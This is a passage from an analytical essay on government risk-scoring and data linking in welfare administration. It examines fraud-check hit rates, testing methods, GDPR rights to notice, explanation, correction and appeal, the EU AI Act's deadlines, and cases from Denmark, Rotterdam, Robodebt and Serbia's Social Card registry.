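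The reply corrects some of the criticism but leaves two weaknesses. The board says it uses people's contact with regional authorities as a sign of where they live. Danish regions run the hospitals, so some of these contacts could reveal illness, and EU law can treat data that indirectly reveal sensitive facts as sensitive. The missing demographic data is also a poor reason not to test. The agency already uses citizenship as an input, so it could at least count its flags by citizenship, then delete the names and keep the totals.

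On proportionality, the board gave the example of pensioners who may have moved abroad. The software ruled out 98 percent of pensioners, and staff opened 351 cases in 2023. The agency made 36 decisions that year, which will prevent 9.2 million kroner in wrongful payments, or about 256,000 kroner per decision. If those decisions came from the 351 cases, about one investigation in ten succeeded. A low hit rate may be defensible when the sums are large and the check intrudes little on privacy, but this check required the agency to process every pensioner's data.

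*Effektmåling af kommunernes kontrolindsats 2025*, a survey by KL, the association of Danish municipalities, reports how often municipal control cases led to a repayment claim or a saving. Of the 6,443 cases that municipalities handled from the Joint Data Unit in 2025, 25 percent did, the same rate as for anonymous tips. The rate was 40 percent for cases that began within the municipality, and these brought in more than three times as much per case.

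This is not a controlled comparison, because municipal staff often start with a specific doubt about someone they know, while the registers may reveal cases nobody would otherwise have noticed. The figure also covers only cases municipalities took up. In 2023, Copenhagen was pursuing only 13 percent of the cases the unit flagged, according to Lighthouse Reports. Still, an agency that merges the records of much of the population should be able to show that its methods work better than anonymous tips.

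### What a modest gain means for fraud checks

Suppose 5 percent of benefit recipients in the invented city break the rules. If inspectors check 1,000 people at random under use B, they find 50 incorrect claims. With a model 50 percent better than random selection, like Rotterdam's, they find 75, and the other 925 checks find nothing. The model therefore leads to 25 more incorrect claims being found and 25 fewer needless checks. If the city has 30,000 recipients, 1,500 have incorrect claims, and inspectors using the model's list miss 1,425 of them. For half of the checks to succeed, the model's list would have to contain ten times as many incorrect claims as a random selection.

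The 5 percent figure is uncertain. Lighthouse Reports notes that consulting firms put welfare fraud at nearly 5 percent of spending, while some national auditors put it between 0.2 and 0.4 percent. These are shares of spending, which can differ from the share of recipients who break the rules. Rotterdam's random checks found breaches in 21 percent of cases because they included honest mistakes. If only 1 percent of the invented city's recipients broke the rules, 1,000 checks guided by the same model would find 15 of them.

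### What a mistake costs in outreach, and whether take-up rises

A much weaker model is good enough for Use A. If only 75 of 1,000 subsidy letters in the invented city reach a household that qualifies and has not claimed, the other 925 households throw away a letter. Missing an eligible household is the more serious error, so the city can lower the threshold and write to more people.

The training data describe people who successfully applied in the past, so a model that looks for similar households may overlook people who struggle to apply because they read the language poorly or have no internet access. The invented city may not need a model at all, because a prediction is useful only where the necessary facts are missing, and the tax authority's yes-or-no answer already shows whose income is low enough.

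There is surprisingly little evidence that linking data raises take-up, although many governments cite this as an aim. Catalonia's energy-poverty system remains the clearest case, but nobody has published the size of its gain. The OECD mentions that municipalities previously applied the law in different ways, so some of the gain may come from using the same rules everywhere.

De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but do not apply. If the invented city tried this, it could measure the effect cheaply by identifying 2,000 households, writing to a random half of them and writing to the rest three months later. If 180 of the first 1,000 claimed the subsidy in that time and 60 of the other 1,000 claimed it without a letter, the letters produced 120 extra claims. The delay costs some families money, so the test is easiest to justify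 when the city cannot send all the letters at once anyway.

### Tests to pass before use

A risk model should first be shown to beat a simpler method. In the invented city's earlier trial, 30 percent of the cases flagged by comparing declared and recorded income turned out to be incorrect claims. At that rate, 1,000 checks would find 300 incorrect claims, four times as many as the model. The city should use the comparison first and judge the model only by what it adds among the remaining recipients. If a short checklist works nearly as well as the model for those recipients, the city should prefer the checklist, because staff can explain it to the person concerned.

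The city should then remove each data source in turn, retrain the model and compare the results. The invented city might find this:

| Data used | Incorrect claims found in 1,000 checks |
|---|---|
| All four sources | 75 |
| Without income records | 54 |
| Without benefit history | 67 |
| Without household data from the registry | 74 |
| Without address history | 75 |

Income records clearly help, but the city has no justification for keeping address history. It should also drop the household data unless a larger test shows a real benefit, since one extra claim in 1,000 checks could easily be luck. When two sources contain much the same information, removing either one alone changes little, so the city has to repeat the test after each removal. To compare two versions of the model, it needs to check only the names that appear on one list but not the other. If the lists share 900 of their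 1,000 names, that leaves 100 names to check on each.

The last test compares error rates between groups. Staff need to check the claims of a random sample of recipients, whatever their model scores, because a file of flagged people contains no missed cases. For each group, they should calculate the share of honest people the model flags, the share of flags that are wrong and the share of incorrect claims the model misses. Before seeing the results, the city must decide which gap between groups matters most and how large a gap it will accept. For use B, I would give priority to the share of honest people flagged, because they could face needless investigations. For use A, the share of eligible households missed is more important.

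The rate at which the model flags honest people is hard to measure for small groups. If the invented city checks 2,000 recipients at random and 5 percent belong to a particular minority, the sample contains 100 people from that group. The model might flag five honest people among them, and two more or fewer would change the rate by about 40 percent. The city should then check more people from the group or record the result as unknown, since there may still be a gap that it couldn't measure.

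## Automated decisions, notice and appeal

Even a well-tested model flags some people whose claims are correct. The harm to them depends on what an official does with the flag and on whether they learn of it in time to object. European law gives them several rights, but some of the strongest apply only when a computer has in effect made the decision, so agencies have a reason to say that a person made it.

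### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to avoid decisions that a computer makes on its own, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right also applies to decisions by software that does not use AI, such as a program that stops a payment whenever a tax record shows a wage above a fixed limit.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether a score can be such a decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

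On that view, the woman could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA did not owe her one because it had made no decision, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU closed this gap by holding that the score itself was the decision, because the lender drew "strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome therefore depended on a finding about what lenders did in practice.

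Two welfare models with similar designs can get different results under this test. Rotterdam investigated the people with the highest scores each year, so who faced an investigation depended largely on the score. Copenhagen pursued only 13 percent of the cases that Denmark's Joint Data Unit flagged, so a flag there had much less effect on the outcome.

The SCHUFA judgment leaves two doubts about whether Article 22 of the GDPR covers fraud checks. First, the article applies only if an investigation affects people about as much as a refused loan does. A home visit or a suspended payment probably qualifies, but a letter asking for a payslip may not. The Dutch court in the SyRI case found that a risk report significantly affects private life, but did not rule on Article 22. Second, the CJEU relied partly on the gap in legal protection that could arise when one company calculates a score and another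 acts on it. No such gap exists when one city does both. The effect on the resident is the same, though, so a city would be unwise to rely on this difference.

If Article 22 applies, the decision is unlawful unless an exception covers it, even if the person affected never complains. The exceptions are a contract, explicit consent and a law that authorises the decision, and a welfare office will nearly always have to rely on the last. According to the CJEU, that law must require sound statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. It must also let people reach a human, give their side and challenge the result. Decisions based on health or other sensitive data need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, which matters if the benefit history in use B includes disability payments.

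Use A probably falls outside Article 22, because a letter about a subsidy doesn't change anyone's legal position. If the invented city paid the subsidy automatically, it would be making an automated decision and would need a law that allows this, even if the decision benefited the recipient.

### What the agency has to explain

A person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it disclosed suggested that she was creditworthy, which contradicted its assessment.

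An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the firm to disclose its formula, the value it had assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU instead required the firm to explain, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

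Suppose the invented city investigates everyone who scores above 0.60 under use B, and one recipient scores 0.71. The city could tell her that the tax file shows an undeclared wage of €1,450 a month, and that without it she would have scored 0.22. Changing only her benefit history would have left her at 0.66, still above the threshold. She could then check the wage against her payslips, whereas a printout of the model's 500 decision trees would not help her.

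Such explanations can mislead when a decision depends on several facts. In the earlier points example, a second address added 5 points and low water use added 2, with a cut-off of 6. Removing either one would have kept the woman off the list. A letter that mentioned only her water use would be true, but it would leave out the second address, which added more points.

A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled against an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. Telangana's argument that its supplier had rights over the code would therefore not be enough on its own to deny access in the EU.

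A law that satisfies Article 23 of the GDPR can restrict the explanation people receive of an automated decision, to stop them from evading fraud checks. Even then, a judge could confidentially examine the indicators used in those checks.

### What makes human review real

An agency can avoid Article 22 by having an official make the decision, but the official has to do more than approve the computer's result. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, the official must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data.

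In practice, reviewers may rarely change automated decisions. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile, but the digital rights group Panoptykon found that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. They lacked time, and some worried about having to justify the change to their superiors. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

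The evidence that officials trust computers too much is mixed. In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people to make a decision with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In one experiment, they followed advice more readily when it fitted an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more careful. If blind trust is not the main problem, workload and fear of blame deserve more attention than warnings about trusting computers.

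The legal scholar Ben Green is more pessimistic. In 2022 he reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the role these policies give them. He argued that oversight then makes a flawed tool seem legitimate and shifts the blame to staff. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt the tool.

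The reviewer also needs information that the computer lacks. Kersing's 2026 dissertation *The Digital Welfare State*, which is mainly about Rotterdam, describes how contact between officials and benefit recipients has partly moved from conversations to screens. The first contact is now typically a form, and later exchanges focus on collecting information, filling gaps and correcting mistakes. A reviewer who knows someone only through these records will struggle to notice what they leave out. The study is qualitative, so it helps explain why review might fail but does not measure how often it does.

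Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how people can be wrongly told they owe money when an agency largely drops human checks. From 2016, the welfare agency compared benefit claims with annual tax records and spread each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then lived on benefits appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, and therefore to owe money. People had to disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips several years old. According to Kersing, more than half a million people received incorrect demands. An official could have cleared many of these people by asking for their dates of employment.

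In the invented city's trial, the income comparison flagged 400 people, of whom 280 had correct claims. If caseworkers had reviewed those flags before any inspection and passed on 396, they could have cleared at most four of the 280, and the city would have reason to doubt that they were reviewing the flags at all. Clearing more people would not prove that the review was good, since staff might be clearing the wrong ones. The city can test this by putting 50 old cases with known false matches into a practice queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

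Reviewers also need time. At 15 minutes a case, 400 cases take 100 hours, and phone calls to recipients or employers add to that. The rules should not make it harder to clear someone than to pursue them. In Telangana, officials had to supply reasons and evidence only when they overruled the software. Requiring a short reason for either decision would remove the incentive to agree with it.

### Notice when the data come from elsewhere

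People can challenge a link only if they know about it. When a city obtains personal data from another agency, Article 14 of the GDPR requires it to tell the people concerned who is using their data, why and on what legal basis. It must also tell them what kinds of data it has, where the data came from and what rights they have. It must do this within a month, or sooner if it contacts the person or passes on the data before then. According to the CJEU, Article 14 also covers data that an organisation generates itself, which would include a risk score.

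There are four exceptions:

- the person already has the information
- giving notice is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the purpose of the processing
- a law expressly provides for the city to obtain the data and protects people's interests
- professional secrecy requires the data to stay confidential

The second exception is the easiest to abuse, because any large project would require sending many letters. It is mainly meant for archives, research and statistics, and an agency that relies on it must still protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information. Article 13, which applies when people supplied the data themselves, does not include this exception.

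A Danish case shows how a regulator may view a request to skip individual notice. The agency that runs student grants wanted to train an AI tool on about 3,000 old applications for a disability supplement. The tool would check whether new applicants had attached enough documents and send doubtful cases to staff. Rijo (2026), in *Danish watchdog rejects web notice for AI trained on 3,000 student aid*, reports that the data protection authority, Datatilsynet, accepted in an opinion of 12 June 2024 that existing law allowed the agency to build the tool. But it said that a notice on the agency's website was not enough, and that the agency had to inform the applicants by post or digital mail.

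The tool had a modest task, and the agency insisted it would not help decide who got the money. The training files were far more intrusive than that task suggests, since they included identity numbers, incomes, and details of people's health and private lives. The authority called the applicants "a vulnerable target group". Few of them would have had reason to check the website of an office that had decided their case years earlier. Notifying the 3,000 people directly would also have taken little effort, since the agency could presumably reach most of them by digital mail.

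In a January 2024 presentation, Datatilsynet (2024) had already said that a new purpose brings a new duty to inform people, and it listed training and operating an AI system among the purposes. In its 2024 opinion, it also distinguished between the two stages, finding that the agency could train the tool under existing law but needed "a relatively clear supplementary national legal basis" to use it on new applications.

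Parliament provided that basis in June 2025. The resulting order, Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse om Uddannelses- og Forskningsstyrelsens anvendelse af kunstig intelligens*, lets the agency use AI where necessary to support its casework. Its opening section covers student aid in general, a much broader scope than the document check the agency had described. According to Folketinget's *L 152 spørgsmål 1*, Datatilsynet had also proposed that the agency assess the risks before AI supports any casework. The minister answered in 2025 that the agency was preparing a pilot.

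In the invented city, use B concerns at most 30,000 people, all of whom already receive letters about their benefits, so the city can hardly argue that notifying each of them would be disproportionate. Use A may involve checking the incomes of many more residents, most of whom will never get a subsidy letter. The tax authority could notify these residents by enclosing a short notice with the tax assessments it already sends.

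### Access, objection and a correction that reaches every copy

Article 15 lets people see the data an organisation holds about them and learn where it came from and who has received it. In December 2021, a benefit recipient identified as Mrs. Ceylan told a Rotterdam council committee that citizens should have complete insight into their data, including files, notifications and notes. Article 15 already covers nearly all of what she asked for. But earlier studies that Kersing cites found that recipients often do not know that municipalities use their data, and lack the knowledge and resources to challenge decisions.

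Those who do ask may get the answer too late to use it. An organisation has one month to reply, or three if the request is complex. Goldschmieding (2026), in *Nytt om personvern*, reports that Denmark's tax administration took an average of 100.66 days between 2019 and 2024, and that Datatilsynet seriously criticised it for the delays. Dutch residents generally have six weeks to object to an official decision, so with a similar delay the file would arrive about two months after the deadline. A city can avoid this problem by enclosing the matched records with any letter warning that a payment is at risk.

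Article 21 lets people object, on grounds relating to their own situation, when an agency relies on its public task as the legal basis for using their data. The agency must then stop using the data unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh the person's interests. A woman in hiding from a former partner might object to an outreach project that adds her new address to another file. The right does not apply when a law obliges the agency to process the data, so it will rarely stop a mandatory income check.

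Article 16 entitles people to have wrong data corrected. In a linked dataset, they first have to find out whether the error is in the original record or in the link. If the tax authority recorded someone's wage incorrectly, it must correct its own file, or the next update will bring the error back. If the wage belongs to another person, the city has to remove the link instead.

Article 19 requires the city to tell every recipient of the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Suppose the invented city has copied a false match into four places: the linked dataset, an investigator's file, a national benefit agency's system and the data used to train its model. If each office acts on 90 percent of the corrections it receives, all four copies will be right only about 66 percent of the time. The city should therefore ask each office to confirm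 the change and keep the case open until all of them have.

Correcting a record does not undo the effects of the error, so the city must also recalculate the score, cancel any investigation that depended on the old score and tell the person when it has done so. If an appeal overturns a finding of overpayment, the analysts must also correct the outcome in the training data. Otherwise the model will continue to learn from an overpayment that never happened.

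### The AI Act's rules on welfare

The EU's AI Act imposes duties beyond those in the GDPR, depending on what a system does, but it does not cover every automated check. The trained risk model counts as AI, but Use B's plain comparison of two income figures probably does not, because people wrote its rule.

The Act bans social scoring. An AI system may not rate people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission gave an example of banned scoring: a welfare agency estimates the risk of fraud from facts with no apparent connection to it, such as a spouse's nationality or whether someone has an internet connection. An agency may still use relevant, lawfully collected data to check whether it is paying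 benefits correctly.

This makes some of Rotterdam's inputs, such as whether people played sports, hard to defend today. But the guidelines are not binding, and many inputs are harder to judge. A second address is obviously connected to a housing benefit, even if it also tends to single out separated parents. In May 2026, the Commission judged it too early to assess how the bans were working, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

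The Act treats AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It does not expressly mention choosing whom to investigate. A city could argue that its model only selects files and that whether the benefit continues depends on the investigation. That reading would exclude the models that have done the most documented harm from the high-risk category. The Commission published draft guidelines on the classification in May 2026, and a cautious city would treat use B as high-risk in the meantime. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a decision, but never those that profile people.

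A public body that uses a high-risk system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. The body must also tell the people affected that it is using the system, and register this use in an EU database. Before it first uses the system, it must assess the effects on fundamental rights. The assessment describes how and how often the body will use the system, who may be harmed and how, who will oversee the system, and how people can complain.

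Much of this overlaps with the data protection impact assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets agencies refer to the relevant parts of that assessment instead of repeating them. This saves paperwork, but an old assessment limited to data security will not cover what happens to a family whose payment stops.

The amendment also no longer requires agencies to ensure that staff understand AI sufficiently, only to support them in learning about it, which is a step backwards for human review. Agencies may now process sensitive data, under strict conditions, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This weakens the Danish benefits agency's argument that it could not test for discrimination because it held no demographic data. The provision allows agencies that only use such a system to run these tests, but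 does not require them to.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation when an agency bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a person made the final decision, so it covers cases outside Article 22 of the GDPR, where an agency could otherwise avoid giving an explanation by adding a human reviewer.

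Negotiators provisionally agreed on later deadlines for the Act on 7 May 2026. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. The dates for welfare systems are now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Wider permission to use sensitive data to detect bias | 27 July 2026 |
| Registration and the right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, but see below |
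| High-risk classification, human oversight, notice to people and the fundamental rights assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for public authorities' older systems | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The amended AI Act postpones only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. The provisions in the third row, on registration and the right to an explanation, are elsewhere in the Act, so formally they already apply. But they concern high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Until then, an agency could plausibly refuse an explanation under the AI Act, so residents have a stronger case under the GDPR where Article 22 applies.

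The rule in the last row gives agencies a reason to launch systems early. If the invented city launched its model in November 2027, it could wait until August 2030 to meet the high-risk duties, unless it significantly changed the design. It is unclear whether retraining a model every year, as Rotterdam did, would count as a significant design change.

### Serbia's Social Card registry

The Social Card registry in Serbia, which is outside the EU, shows that an official's formal role may do little to help people whose linked records are wrong. The registry began operating in March 2022 with World Bank support. It combines well over 100 kinds of data from government databases about people who apply for or receive social assistance, and about their relatives. It alerts social workers to facts that may affect a payment.

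In December 2023, Amnesty International reported that people had lost assistance because the data were wrong or out of date, or because the registry treated a one-off payment as income. One Roma woman lost her support after receiving a donation towards a family funeral. Correcting the data would not have helped her, because the donation was real and someone had to recognise that it was not income she could live on. Roma families who collect scrap for a living faced a similar problem when records of occasional sales made them look better off than they were.

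People had 15 days to appeal to the ministry, and could then go to court. That is very little time to find out which database caused the problem and persuade another office to correct it. Many had no lawyer, and they went without the assistance in the meantime.

The government defended the registry as a way to distribute assistance more fairly and direct it to those who need it most. That aim is legitimate, since money paid to people who do not qualify is unavailable to those who do. The government also stressed that social workers, not software, make the decisions. This argument is weaker, because a social worker who sees an official income figure and has little time or authority to question it will usually act on it. Amnesty International's interviews cannot show how often this happened, and some people will have lost assistance because they no longer qualified.

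A11 Initiative, a Serbian organisation for economic and social rights, asked for the software's source code, but the ministry refused to release it. A11 also challenged the law before the Constitutional Court in 2022. When Amnesty International published its report, 21 months after the registry started, the court had not ruled and the registry was still in use.

### If use B flags the wrong person

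Suppose a benefit recipient in the invented city has a twin sister who earns €1,450 a month. The matching software confuses the two, and use B flags the recipient for an undeclared wage. A letter arrives giving her two weeks to respond. She would then take these steps:

1. She replies in writing that the wage is not hers and asks for her payment to continue while the city checks. The letter should already name the employer and the source of the record, and give the number of an independent adviser.
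2. She requests her file, including the matched record, her score and the list of everyone who has received them. If the score largely decided that the city would investigate her, she also asks how it was calculated. She does not wait for the answer before taking the next steps.
3. She disputes the accuracy of the record and asks the city to restrict its use under Article 18. The city may then store the record but can use it only in limited cases, for example to defend a legal claim.
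4. She asks a caseworker to compare the identity number on the tax record with hers. This settles the matter in minutes, and she does not have to hand over her sister's payslips.
5. If the city stops her payment anyway, she files an appeal before the deadline, even if her file has not arrived. She can also ask a court for an urgent order to restore the payment, because her rent will be due long before the appeal ends.
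6. Once the city accepts the mistake, she asks for any money it withheld and for written confirmation that every recipient has corrected its copy. She also asks the city to record that the sisters are different people.
7. If the city does not correct its records, she can complain to the data protection authority free of charge, or go to court and claim compensation for the harm. The authority can order the city to remove the false link but usually cannot restore a benefit, while the court that hears her benefit appeal may restore the payment and leave the link in place. She may therefore need both.
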